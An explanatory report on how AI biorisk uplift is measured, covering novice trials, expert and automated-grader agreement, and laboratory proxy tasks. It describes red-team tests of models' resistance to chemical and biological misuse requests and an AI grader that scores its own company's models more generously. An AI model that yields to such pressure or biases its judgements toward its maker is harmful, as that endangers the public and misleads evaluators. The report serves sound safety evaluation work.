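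The Claude 4 groups scored much higher than the internet-only group, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures. Opus 4 helped the most. These results differed markedly from RAND's and OpenAI's, but the models were newer and didn't refuse, and the participants had more time than OpenAI's. Any of these could explain part of the difference. Each group also had only nine people. At that size, the same type of test would miss a real effect of 0.8 standard deviations slightly more than half the time. A trial this small can detect a very large benefit, but finding no difference would be only weak evidence that the models don't help.

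Anthropic weighed the scores alongside expert red-teaming and several sets of questions before it decided to strengthen Opus 4's safeguards. It did not use a formula to turn the scores into a decision.

Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* argues that existing evaluations give only limited information about the danger of biological weapons. It still calls Anthropic's precaution "largely justified" because the results make such a danger plausible. A small trial can reasonably support a precaution on those grounds.

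Anthropic later moved to harder tasks. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists one uplift trial on virology protocols and another on creative biology. The latest published figures are for Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. *Section 2*, a set of online notes on its system card, reports that participants with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures in the virology trial, compared with 6.6 for those with Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for those with Opus 4.5. No participant produced a complete protocol.

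If a critical failure is an error that would stop the work, a single one is enough to make a protocol fail. The average still matters because it affects how often someone might produce a protocol with none. If failures occurred at random, an average of 6.6 would leave about one protocol in 735 without any, and an average of 4.3 would leave about one in 74. Both real shares are probably higher, since failures tend to cluster in the work of weaker participants. Cutting the average by about a third could therefore make protocols without critical failures roughly ten times as common, but a small trial would probably still not contain one.

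These averages are also uncertain. Users of Opus 4.6 made more critical failures than users of the older Opus 4.5. The newer model may have been worse at this task, but different participants or luck could also explain the result. Comparing the model with older Claude models measures progress between releases, while measuring uplift requires a comparison with the internet.

Anthropic ran a second trial of Mythos Preview with a catastrophic biological scenario. *Section 2* reports that no plan was judged both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. Requiring both makes sense because a model may greatly improve a plan that still fails, or add little to one that would succeed.

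### A trial with an answer key

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) avoided some of the difficulties of judging plans by using mostly questions with known answers. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They worked entirely on computers ("in silico") on eight sets of tasks related to biosecurity, and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Those in the chatbot condition could use several leading models from 2025.

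For three of the eight sets, including the virology troubleshooting test on which Claude had overtaken experts, each question listed several statements and participants had to select every correct one. The researchers compared each selection with the answer key and separately counted how many changes it would need to match. Specialists' judgement went into the questions and the key before the trial began. No expert had to decide whether an answer was convincing, so a wrong answer could not gain credit for being polished.

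That advantage matters because chatbots changed how people wrote. Zhang and colleagues found that people with chatbots used about 38 more words per response in their written explanations, and more step-by-step lists. An expert could have guessed from these differences which explanations came from the chatbot condition, even without a label.

Chatbots raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%, which is about three and a half times as high. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87, but these figures are odds ratios. Odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so they rise faster than accuracy. The effect is still large, and the interval is well above 1, which would mean no effect.

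On the virology test, novices averaged 27.7% with chatbots and 5.1% without them. Experts who used the internet averaged 22.2%. Novices with chatbots beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert comparison. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the result doesn't show that a novice with a chatbot knows as much as a specialist with plenty of time.

The task most like writing a plan, a long virology design exercise, gave a different result. Participants without chatbots scored 58.2% and those with chatbots scored 53.4%, a difference that could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the chatbots didn't help because all participants had received the key scientific paper. If so, much of a chatbot's value may lie in finding the right source. But the researchers accidentally left out part of the instructions, and some models refused to help, so this exercise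 is weak evidence either way.

The novices were also poor judges of their own answers. When they said they were 100% confident, those with chatbots averaged about 45% and those without averaged about 35%. So even when chatbots lead to better answers, beginners may still be unable to tell when a chatbot is wrong. On many sets, the chatbots alone did better than the novices who used them, which suggests that people often failed to get or accept the best available answer. A trial with novices may therefore underestimate how much the same model could help someone who uses it well.

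The design has its own weaknesses. Only ten people, none with a science background, answered the written and multiple-choice questions. They alternated between working with and without chatbots, so the researchers could compare each person with themselves, but ten is a small sample however many questions they answer. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and usually did one coding or design task each, under a randomly assigned condition.

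An answer key also limits what a trial can test. It works for a question about one laboratory problem, but nobody has a key for an attack that has never happened, so it is hard to score a whole new plan objectively.

### Which early faults later trials repaired

In their 2024 review, Peppin and colleagues criticised the early studies for small samples, limited variety among participants and incomplete reporting. They list 9 to 12 participants for the classroom exercise, 45 for RAND and 100 for OpenAI. Anthropic's earlier test of Claude 3 found "minor uplift", but they couldn't find how many participants it had or what expertise they had, and couldn't tell whether the result was statistically significant.

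The figure of 45 for RAND overstates the effective sample size. Participants worked in teams that each wrote one plan, so the main comparison was between eight plans and four.

| Fault in early work | What later trials did | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| No internet-only group | Mouton and colleagues and OpenAI added one | Recent Claude figures compare models with older models |
| Refusals hid what the model knew | OpenAI's experts and Anthropic's participants used models that didn't refuse | A released model with safeguards may help less |
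| Only a few hours to work | Anthropic allowed two days, and Zhang and colleagues up to 13 hours | Real attackers have no deadline |
| One model at a time | Zhang and colleagues offered several | Their models date from 2025 |
| Too few people to detect a modest effect | Zhang and colleagues found a large, clear effect | Anthropic's Opus 4 groups had eight to ten people |

Although the trials have changed, the field may have continued to depend on one contractor for expertise. Peppin and colleagues note that Deloitte acquired Gryphon Scientific, the contractor involved in three of the early studies, in April 2024. Deloitte graded the Opus 4 trial a year later, though the individual graders may have been different people.

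Peppin and colleagues also pointed out that no study had measured how better access to information affects the later stages of an attack. Larger groups and better blinding can't fill that gap. On OpenAI's scale, only a 10 meant that a participant had completed the task, but the company treated 8 as a cause for concern. Nobody knows how often a person could succeed with a plan that scores 8, or whether that rate is much different for a plan that scores 6. Researchers could investigate this safely by having experts score written protocols for a harmless procedure, then asking people to carry them out in a laboratory.

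## How far experts agree with each other and with automated graders

Uplift trials, system cards and newspaper investigations all rely on expert verdicts, which mean little if another qualified expert would have given different ones. Researchers can check this by having several people score the same material separately and measuring how closely their scores agree, which is called inter-rater reliability. Experts can agree and still be wrong, as when most of the cancer researchers in the forecasting study made the same mistake. But if they disagree, either some of them are wrong or they are answering different questions.

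### Why 80% agreement can be poor

Two experts can agree on most outputs and still often disagree about which ones are workable. Suppose they read the same 100 outputs, each calls 20 workable, and their verdicts match on 80. They both rejected 70 of those 80 and both approved the other ten, so the second expert approved only half of the outputs that the first called workable. Someone who rejected all 100 without reading them would also match the first expert on 80.

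Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 meaning no better than chance. If each expert approved 20% of the 100 outputs at random, they would on average both approve 4 (0.2 × 0.2 = 4%) and both reject 64 (0.8 × 0.8 = 64%), so they would agree on 68. The real experts agreed on 80, which is 12 of the 32 remaining outputs, so kappa is 12/32, or 0.375.

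| Outputs each expert calls workable | Outputs they agree on | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 of 100 | 80 | 50 | 0.60 |
| 20 of 100 | 80 | 68 | 0.375 |
| 5 of 100 | 94 | 90.5 | 0.37 |

The last row shows a weakness of kappa. When almost every output fails, a few disagreements are enough to lower kappa, even though the experts disagree about only six outputs in 100. Some researchers therefore prefer AC1, a statistic that estimates chance agreement differently. For the two experts who each approve 20 outputs, AC1 is 0.71, nearly double the kappa. A report can avoid the problem by printing the counts (10 approved by both, 70 rejected by both, 20 disputed), because readers can then calculate whichever statistic they trust.

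Many reports give only the raw percentage of agreement. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), a critique of how researchers evaluate AI systems, cites a study in which 40 contractors ranked model answers and the researchers reported 72–77% agreement without correcting for chance. Similarly, in *Autorubric* (2026), an automated grader matched human marks on 78.0% of 819 decisions about college chemistry answers, and on 80.7% after it received five marked examples. That 80.7% would correspond to a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of about 0.61 if the students met half of the marking criteria, and about 0.40 if they met four-fifths.

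Kappa suits verdicts such as "workable" and "unworkable". Researchers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC) for scores on a scale. The ICC is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items rather than from the raters or random error.

### Three experts on chemical and biological answers

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, tested 12 commercial models on chemical and biological misuse. They scored each model's "defence", or how well it resisted five rounds of increasing pressure, and its "harm", or how usable its answers were when it complied with a separate set of questions. An automated grader did most of the scoring. To check the grader, three experts in chemical and biological safety independently scored 50 of the defence conversations and 50 of the harm answers, without seeing the models' names or the grader's scores.

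| Average score out of 100 | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Automated grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence (higher is safer) | 62.9 | 62.1 | 51.2 | 82.5 |
| Harm (higher is more dangerous) | 46.1 | 43.7 | 36.3 | 60.4 |

The experts agreed closely, with an intraclass correlation (ICC) of 0.91 for defence and 0.85 for harm. The third expert gave lower scores than the others, scored in steps of five, and never gave full marks on any part of the harm scale. When Jin and colleagues stretched that expert's harm scores to cover the full range, the ICC for harm rose to 0.91, so some of the disagreement reflects how the expert used the scale rather than a different view of the answers.

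The harm score has four parts: how complete an answer is, how easily someone could carry it out, how accessible the resources are, and how far it goes beyond public sources. The experts agreed least on the last part, which comes closest to measuring uplift. Two experts' scores for it averaged just above 4 out of 25, while the third's averaged 9.8. The harm score has no separate part for correctness, so the high ICC shows that the experts found the same answers usable, but not that those answers would work.

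### Three psychiatrists on mental-health answers

Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) used a similar design in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* but got a very different result. Three certified psychiatrists practised together for 90 minutes, then scored 360 chatbot replies to invented messages about problems such as depression, psychosis and addiction. They used five-point scales for eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and the severity of potential harm, and didn't know which model had written each reply.

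Their pooled ICC was 0.269, so only about 27% of the variation in scores came from real differences between the replies. No single quality had an ICC above 0.295, and researchers commonly call an ICC below 0.40 poor.

The psychiatrists disagreed most about some of the gravest subjects. The mean deviation between their scores was about 0.60 points for replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and 0.46 for replies about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The difference between the suicide and ADHD figures is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about 0.14 points. The psychiatrists also disagreed slightly more about mild cases than about moderate ones, so disagreement did not rise steadily with severity.

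Averaging several experts' scores makes the result more reliable. The average of the three psychiatrists had a reliability of 0.525, and by the standard formula it would take nine such experts to pass 0.75, the usual mark for "excellent". *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), a study of simulated counselling sessions, found that single experts had an ICC of only 0.20 to 0.26 on four of the scales. By the same formula, the average of eight to ten such experts would have a reliability of about 0.67 to 0.78.

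Jafari and colleagues object that averaging experts' scores can hide a real dispute. One quality the psychiatrists rated was how clearly a reply stated the chatbot's limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 because those replies didn't explicitly remind the user that they came from an AI and not a professional. Another thought it was enough for a reply to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy, so averaging their scores produces a standard that neither psychiatrist holds.

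### Would weapons experts disagree as much?

One cause of the psychiatrists' disagreement also applies to weapons instructions. A psychiatrist in the study reported having to imagine who would receive each reply, and said another rater might imagine someone else. An expert judging a weapons recipe also has to imagine a user, which is one reason the seven reviewers consulted by The New York Times gave such mixed views. Neither group can check its judgements, because nobody followed up on how users fared.

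The psychiatrists also disagreed partly about values, such as how cautious a chatbot should be with someone in crisis. This cause applies less to dangerous instructions, because whether a chemical step works is a matter of fact, even if nobody can safely test it. *IndoNutriQA* (2026), a study of questions about clinical nutrition, shows how much the distinction between facts and values can matter. Human raters scored the same 50 answers for factual accuracy, completeness and safety. They agreed well on the first two (kappa of 0.78 and 0.75) but not on safety.

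Weapons experts will therefore probably agree more about whether a step is correct than about whether the whole answer is dangerous. In the FUSE study, their scores for whether answers went beyond public sources were uneven, which fits this pattern.

The contrast between an ICC of 0.27 for psychiatrists and about 0.9 for weapons experts also overstates the difference in how closely they agreed. The most generous and the strictest psychiatrist differed by 14% of the scale on average, and the corresponding gap for the defence scores in FUSE was 12%. The ICC depends on how much the items differ as well as on how much the raters do. The FUSE defence conversations ranged from firm refusals to serious failures, and its harm questions ranged from laboratory safety to chemical warfare agents, so experts can easily tell them apart. The psychiatrists read replies from four well-known models, and those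 replies were probably much more alike.

A real expert check is usually more like the psychiatrists' task. A developer or newspaper has already picked out long, detailed answers to dangerous questions and wants to know which of them would work. Because those answers resemble each other, agreement among experts will probably be lower than the FUSE figures. Three experts and 50 items of each kind are also too few to establish how weapons specialists in general would compare.

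Jafari and colleagues warn that experts who discuss their scores at length may converge on one view because of group pressure, as RAND's experts may have done. They suggest that experts instead state their approach before they start scoring. For weapons instructions, each expert could write down the skills, equipment and time they assume the user has. If two experts assumed the same user and still disagreed, an organiser could treat the disagreement as a reason for further review instead of averaging their scores.

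### Similar averages, scattered opinions

Experts also have to judge how much danger such instructions add. In *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting tournaments, to estimate the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people.

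The median expert put the risk in 2028 at 0.3%. That rose to 1.5% assuming a language model had matched the best team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, the set of troubleshooting questions described earlier. It fell back to 0.4% in a scenario with stronger safeguards on models and compulsory screening of synthetic DNA orders. The superforecasters gave similar answers, according to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study.

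Two groups can have similar medians even if the people in each group disagree widely. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues later surveyed 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists about a similar risk. The median was again 0.3%, but a quarter of the answers were at or below 0.005% and a quarter were at or above 1%, which is 200 times as high. Summarizing this survey as "experts estimate a risk of 0.3%" would be accurate but would hide that disagreement.

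The range narrowed considerably three months later, after the participants had learned the results of a laboratory trial and seen each other's forecasts. Because they received both together, it's unclear from the survey whether the new evidence persuaded them or they moved towards the group.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimated that the annual risk of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist might rise from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI enabled many more science undergraduates to make complex pathogens and also did well in a study of attack planning. Experts and forecasters who reviewed the report gave similar medians, but their uncertainty was high, and reading the estimate first may have kept them close to it.

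In the 2025 study, the median forecaster expected language models to match the top virologists on the troubleshooting test only after 2030, but Williams and colleagues found that a model had already done so. In the later survey, the median forecast was that 27% of novices with chatbots would complete three laboratory tasks, but only about 5% did. The virologists were furthest off, with a median of 40%, while the superforecasters' median was 16%. The groups were small, so these differences between them are uncertain.

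The people surveyed underestimated what a model could do on a written test and overestimated what a beginner could do with its help. An expert reading a transcript could make both mistakes. The second would lead the expert to overstate the risk that a novice could carry out the instructions, and it seems easy to make after years of doing the work.

### The case for automated graders

Jin and colleagues had to score 298 scenarios for each of 12 models, or 3,576 five-round conversations, plus up to 2,400 answers to the harm questions. An expert who spent ten minutes on each conversation would need almost 600 hours for the conversations alone. An automated grader can do the work quickly, cheaply and without fatigue, and fewer people have to read dangerous text.

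Graders have matched experts closely on some harmless scientific material. In *LabOPBench* (2026), a set of questions about laboratory decisions, two experts and a pair of automated graders separately scored answers from a Claude model. The experts' average and the graders' average were within 1.4 percentage points of each other in all five subject categories. In *ChemExplain* (2026), eight chemistry experts and an automated grader rated the quality of 600 chemistry questions. These and other comparisons give the following results:

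| Study and what people scored | Experts with each other | Grader with experts | Statistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ChemExplain*, quality of questions | 0.91 | 0.92 | AC2 |
| *IndoNutriQA*, factual accuracy | 0.78 | 0.71 | Weighted kappa |
| *IndoNutriQA*, completeness | 0.75 | 0.62 | Weighted kappa |
| Jin and colleagues, defence | 0.91 | 0.51 | ICC |
| Jin and colleagues, harm | 0.85 | 0.51 | ICC |

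The figures are comparable only within a row, because the studies used different statistics. AC2 is the version of AC1 for rating scales, and like AC1 it can stay high when nearly every rating is the same. This matters for *ChemExplain*, where the experts' average rating was 4.53 and every question passed the acceptance mark of 4.0. The experts also saw only questions that had passed screening, so they could not have found good questions that it wrongly rejected.

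The grader did worst on defence and harm, which are also the most relevant to a weapons check. Jin and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, and a stronger one might do better. But GPT-4o-mini also graded nutrition, where it came close to the experts on factual accuracy, so the difficulty of the task probably matters too.

### How well can anyone validate a grader?

Jin and colleagues point out that disagreement among experts limits how well anyone can validate a grader against them. If experts contradict each other, no grader can match them all, and a grader may score low because of their disagreement.

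However, the limit is a little higher than the experts' agreement with each other. Suppose that two equally reliable experts' scores have a correlation of 0.5 because each expert makes random errors. A flawless grader's scores would have a correlation of about 0.71 (the square root of 0.5) with either expert's, because only the expert's scores would contain errors. The correlation with the average of several experts' scores would be even higher. This may help explain how a grader can agree with experts as well as they agree with each other, as in *ChemExplain*. A perfect grader could also look mediocre when compared with a panel like the psychiatrists.

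The FUSE experts agreed well with each other, so disagreement among them doesn't explain why the grader's scores differed from theirs. On average, the grader scored 23.8 points higher than the experts on defence and 18.4 points higher on harm. It therefore made the models look safer under pressure than the experts judged them to be, but made their answers look more dangerous.

The size of the grader's error varied with the experts' verdict, so subtracting a fixed number of points would not correct its scores. Its defence score was typically only 3.5 points too high on conversations that most of the experts called safe, but 46 points too high on those they called unsafe. Its harm score was typically about 32 points too high for answers the experts called safe and only 2 points too high for those they called unsafe. Both patterns suggest that the grader tended to avoid low marks. Part of the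 variation is unavoidable, since a score can't be far above the experts' if theirs is already near the top. But a developer relying on the defence scores would be most misled about the worst failures.

The grader was better at ranking items. Its rankings correlated with the experts' average at 0.78 on defence and 0.63 on harm, so Jin and colleagues use it only to compare models. This restriction is sensible, but a ranking can't show whether the most dangerous model on the list has crossed a capability threshold.

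### Rewarding fluent mistakes

A grader that reads only the text may reward an answer for looking right. In the study of simulated counselling, automated graders often rewarded a respectful tone, coherent structure and quick planning even where emotional depth was limited. In the nutrition study, automated graders rated the answers substantially safer than human raters did. Wu and colleagues' rearranged wikiHow instructions are the clearest case, because the text stayed fluent and the automated rubric almost never detected the wrong order.

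The FUSE grader's high harm scores for answers that experts called safe could be another example. An answer can resemble a complete protocol and still contain little that would help anyone cause harm. Polished text can mislead human experts too, as it did the reviewers of AI-generated research ideas. But an automated grader repeats the same mistake on every similar answer, and this consistency makes the mistake look like a real result.

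A grader can also give higher scores to models from its own company. GPT-4o-mini scored the harm answers of other OpenAI models 7.9 points above the average of five graders from other companies. For the other model families, the difference was only 1.4 to 2.6 points. The extra five or six points are large relative to the gaps between models, since all 12 models' average harm scores lay within 8.6 points of each other. The choice of grader could therefore change which company appears to produce the most dangerous answers.

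Using several graders reduces this bias but not mistakes they all share. The six graders in FUSE agreed less about harm than about defence, so comparing them at least reveals that harm was harder to score. Agreement would have been weaker evidence that their scores were right, because language models learn from much of the same text.

Graders can pick the better of two answers more easily than they can score each out of 100. A grader that scores every answer 20 points too high will still pick the better one, but the instructions in that answer may not work.

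### Dividing the work

A developer can have an automated grader sort thousands of answers and then have experts read a sample. The sample has to include answers that the grader called harmless, because experts who see only the alarming ones will catch the grader's false alarms but not the dangerous answers it missed. Checking the answers rated harmless would catch errors like the grader's largest defence errors in FUSE, where it gave generous scores to conversations that most of the experts judged unsafe.

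The STREAM reporting standard, by McCaslin and colleagues, asks developers who use an automated grader to name the underlying model, describe any changes they made to it, and state whether they compared it with human graders or with other automated ones. The standard accepts either comparison. For weapons instructions, the comparison with humans is much more useful, and developers should report it separately for the answers that experts considered most dangerous, because an overall average can hide a 46-point error.

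## Laboratory tests of AI instructions and of harmless substitutes

Experts and automated graders judge the text of a chatbot's instructions. To find out what happens when somebody follows the instructions, researchers have to have people try them in a laboratory. For weapons, they can only do this with a harmless proxy task.

To apply the result to a weapon, experts must judge how far success at the harmless task predicts success at the dangerous one, and how far volunteers in a supervised, well-stocked laboratory resemble an attacker. No laboratory can safely test either question, so both remain matters of expert opinion. But they are narrower than the question of whether a whole recipe would work, and experts can often tell in which direction a proxy misleads.

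### Choosing a harmless task

Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues list five qualities of a good proxy task in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025). It has to be safe despite any mistakes a beginner is likely to make. Few people should be able to do it without AI, because otherwise the AI has little room to help. It should resemble something a particular kind of attacker would need to do. It should have separate parts, so that a person who fails at one can still attempt the next. Success should be measured with an instrument rather than judged from an observer's impression.

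A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory gave ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory two attempts at getting harmless bacteria to produce a human protein. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five could use only the internet. Three people with the model and one without it finished on the first attempt. After the second attempt, the totals were four with the model and three without it. A laboratory analysis confirmed the protein for three people with the model and two without it.

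Specialists also helped volunteers who got stuck, so some of the internet group's success was due to that help. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that the task was too easy without AI to measure uplift well.

In an earlier version of the exercise, volunteers talked to ChatGPT and showed it the bench on video. It often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. An expert reading that instruction at a desk would have no reason to object to it, because the mistake is obvious only to someone standing in front of the machine. A beginner may spend a long time looking for the button.

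### The trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report a much larger trial, run in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. They defined novices as people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. About four in five of the 153 participants were undergraduates, and half came from biological sciences, so many knew more biology than the average member of the public.

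The organisers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked. At the start, the models included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available in the last weeks. The models ran without the extra filters that developers use to block dangerous requests. Everyone had four hours of training in using chatbots before learning which group they were in.

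The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions to attempt five tasks. They had to measure out tiny volumes of liquid, keep human cells growing, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a harmless virus and measure a quantity of RNA. The organisers treated growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus as the core series of tasks, because together they model the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

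Participants received goals but had to find out for themselves how to do each task. They chose materials from a list that included useless ones, and they could try again as often as time allowed. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from measured the results, and participants got no credit for a good explanation if their cells were dead.

Before the trial began, the organisers registered completion of all three core tasks as its main outcome. Four of the 77 people with AI models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

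### Nine finishers

Nine finishers are too few to say much about the difference between the groups. Two more in the model group would have put it ahead, with 7.8% finishing. If the internet group had stayed at five, the model group would have needed 13 finishers to show a statistically significant benefit under the test that Hong and colleagues used.

Chance may also explain who completed the whole set. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, summarized it in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* (2026). The success rates for each task imply that 14 people with a model produced the virus, the last core task, compared with nine without. But only four of the 14 had also assembled the DNA, compared with five of the nine.

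The ratio of 5.2% to 6.6% is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with the models making a novice anywhere from about a quarter as likely to 2.6 times as likely to finish. The researchers estimated that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds (a rise from 6.6% to about 12%) and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The trial found no significant uplift, but this does not show that the models gave none.

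The organisers had expected many more people to finish.

| Core task | Assumed when planning (internet / with AI) | Result (internet / with AI) |
|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% / 58% | 55% / 69% |
| Assembling DNA | 58.5% / 85.5% | 18% / 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 42% / 63% | 12% / 18% |
| All three | 18.8% / 40.4% | 6.6% / 5.2% |

A trial needs more people when success rates are low. To have a 90% chance of detecting a model that doubles the success rate, organisers would need about 60 people in each group if a quarter of the internet group can do the task, and about 350 if only 6.6% can. This is a drawback of the advice to choose a task that almost nobody can do without AI. The advice works well if most people succeed with the AI, but if most of them also fail, a trial of ordinary size will produce few successes and a very wide interval.

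### Where the models helped

People with AI did slightly worse than the internet group at assembling DNA, the task where the organisers had expected models to help most. It involved more desk work than growing cells, since participants had to analyse sequences and order the right fragments and materials. The models often got these wrong. People with AI submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups requested the correct ones at similar rates.

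The largest benefit was in growing cells, although that task depends on clean technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Of the people with models, 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the rates were 80% and 62.5%, a significant difference. This comparison is a little weaker because it leaves out the people who gave up, and the two groups may have given up for different reasons. People with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average.

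This is some evidence against the view that chatbots can pass on facts but not practical skill. Hong and colleagues say that success at growing cells was much higher than anticipated for a task that supposedly relies on tacit knowledge. But when planning the study, they assumed that 53% of the internet group would succeed, and 55% did. The failures at DNA assembly were more surprising.

Hong and colleagues later combined all five tasks in one statistical model. They assumed that AI has a similar but not identical effect on each task and that some participants are more able than others, so they could use results on the easier tasks to help estimate the effect on the harder ones. They estimated that, on a typical task of this kind, a novice with AI is 1.42 times as likely to succeed as one without it. The 95% credible interval is 0.74 to 2.62, which means the true value has a 95% probability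 of being in that range if the model's assumptions hold. They estimated an 85.5% chance that AI provides any benefit.

The upper limit happens to match the one for the main result, but the main result concerns finishing all three core tasks, while this interval concerns a single typical task. The same model's estimate of the gain for the whole core sequence is 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). Multiplying a gain of 1.42 across three tasks would give nearly 2.9, but that calculation assumes people's results on the tasks were independent, and they were not.

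The 1.42 figure is the trial's best estimate and probably a better guide than the nine finishers. It has two weaknesses. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished. Also, judging by the published success rates, nearly four-fifths of all successes came from two easier tasks, measuring liquids and growing cells. The estimate therefore depends on AI helping with hard tasks much as it helps with easy ones. The DNA results give some reason to doubt this.

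The researchers also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of them, the share of people who completed the step was higher in the model group. (Active Site counts 16 out of 17 in its summary.) This is weaker evidence than 21 separate tests would be, because somebody who reaches the sixth step has passed the first five, so a group that starts well tends to stay ahead. Still, the people who had got further after eight weeks might have finished first given a year.

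### What the participants thought

Participants with access to AI models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Watching someone do lab work may teach more than reading about it. About 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture to the OpenAI or Google models, so they did not show those models what had gone wrong.

Over the weeks, participants without a model became more convinced that one would have helped them, while those with a model became less convinced that it did. Participants who used a model more were not more successful at growing cells. Hong and colleagues suggest that some participants may not have known how to get good advice from a model, in which case more skilled users could gain more than these novices did.

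The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the three companies that developed the models, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Company staff also helped with the design. A finding of modest uplift suits those companies, but the organisers registered their main measure in advance and say that funders had no authority over the design. After the trial ended, the organisers lowered the standard for producing the virus because they had given participants too little material to reach the original one. They made this change before learning who had been in which group.

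### From volunteers to an attacker

Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and, unlike an attacker, did not have to buy anything or hide what they were doing. The organisers kept the tasks separate, so nobody carried a product from the first stage to the last. Active Site says the harmless virus is generally considered simpler to build than influenza. The share of novices who could complete a real attempt is therefore probably lower than the trial's 5% to 7%.

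Other conditions made the trial harder than real life. Participants had 156 hours in the laboratory, were not allowed to study the subject at home, and could not ask anyone for help. An attacker could spend years on the work, recruit a trained partner, or already be a biologist. The trial did not test people with training, who could spot a wrong answer and ask a better question.

Uplift is the difference between two groups' results, so advantages that both groups had may partly cancel out. A stocked laboratory made the work easier with or without a chatbot. It also removed a stage in which a chatbot might have helped a lot or hardly at all, and the comparison can't show which. Hong and colleagues warn against using their figures as a worst-case estimate.

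### Newer models

By early October 2026, nobody had published a comparable laboratory trial with models released that year. Active Site says it is committed to repeating its trial as models and their users improve.

Some parts of the 2025 result may become outdated sooner than others. A better model could stop giving wrong sequences and wrong materials, but it would not improve a beginner's manual skill. Hong and colleagues already point to specialised biology systems that make fewer mistakes in analysing sequences, and GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* (2026) describes AI agents that can increasingly carry out some biological design work themselves. If the trial were repeated today, the DNA task would therefore be the most likely to show a larger difference, though a beginner would still have to do the bench work that follows.

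### Checking written protocols at the bench

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has compared its scores for AI-written instructions with laboratory results. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes how it asks models to write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, and uses automated graders to score them out of ten. A score below five means that at least one essential component is missing. Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink had set out this approach in *Long-Form Tasks* (2024), noting that most evaluations of models used short questions. The institute reports that models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024, and that it confirmed their feasibility by having some of the protocols tried in a laboratory.

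This is stronger evidence than a score alone because someone carried out the instructions, but how much stronger depends on details the institute leaves out. It mentions "select" protocols without saying how many were tested or whether any of them had scored badly. Testing only high-scoring protocols can reveal instructions that looked right and failed, but not ones that the graders wrongly rejected. The institute also doesn't say who did the laboratory work. An experienced technician might have filled small gaps in the text without noticing, as an expert reader does.

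The institute also found that non-experts who used AI models to write protocols for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who used only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is a clear effect on what people can write, but it does not mean that they were 4.7 times as likely to write a feasible protocol. The institute does not give the success rates needed for an exact conversion.

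| If this share succeeds with the internet alone | This share succeeds with AI (odds ratio 4.7) | Times as likely |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 |

Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reported that AI made success "almost five times more likely" and that the institute had tested this in a laboratory. The first claim treats a 4.7-fold increase in the odds of success as an increase in its probability. The second combines two pieces of work. The 4.7 figure is for writing a protocol, and the laboratory tried only a selection of the protocols. Neither piece of work shows that the non-experts could have carried out the protocols they wrote.

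The UK AI Security Institute says that novices in its own studies completed difficult laboratory work with a model's help, but it gives no success rate or comparison group. Five people in the American trial completed a hard set of laboratory tasks without AI, so success with AI does not show that the AI was responsible.

The institute adds that novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed, whereas heavier use made no clear difference in the American trial. The studies may have used different tasks and models. It is also possible that persistent people both ask more questions and finish more experiments. Organisers could distinguish between these explanations by randomly giving some participants more training with the model or a larger allowance of questions.

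### Stand-in proteins

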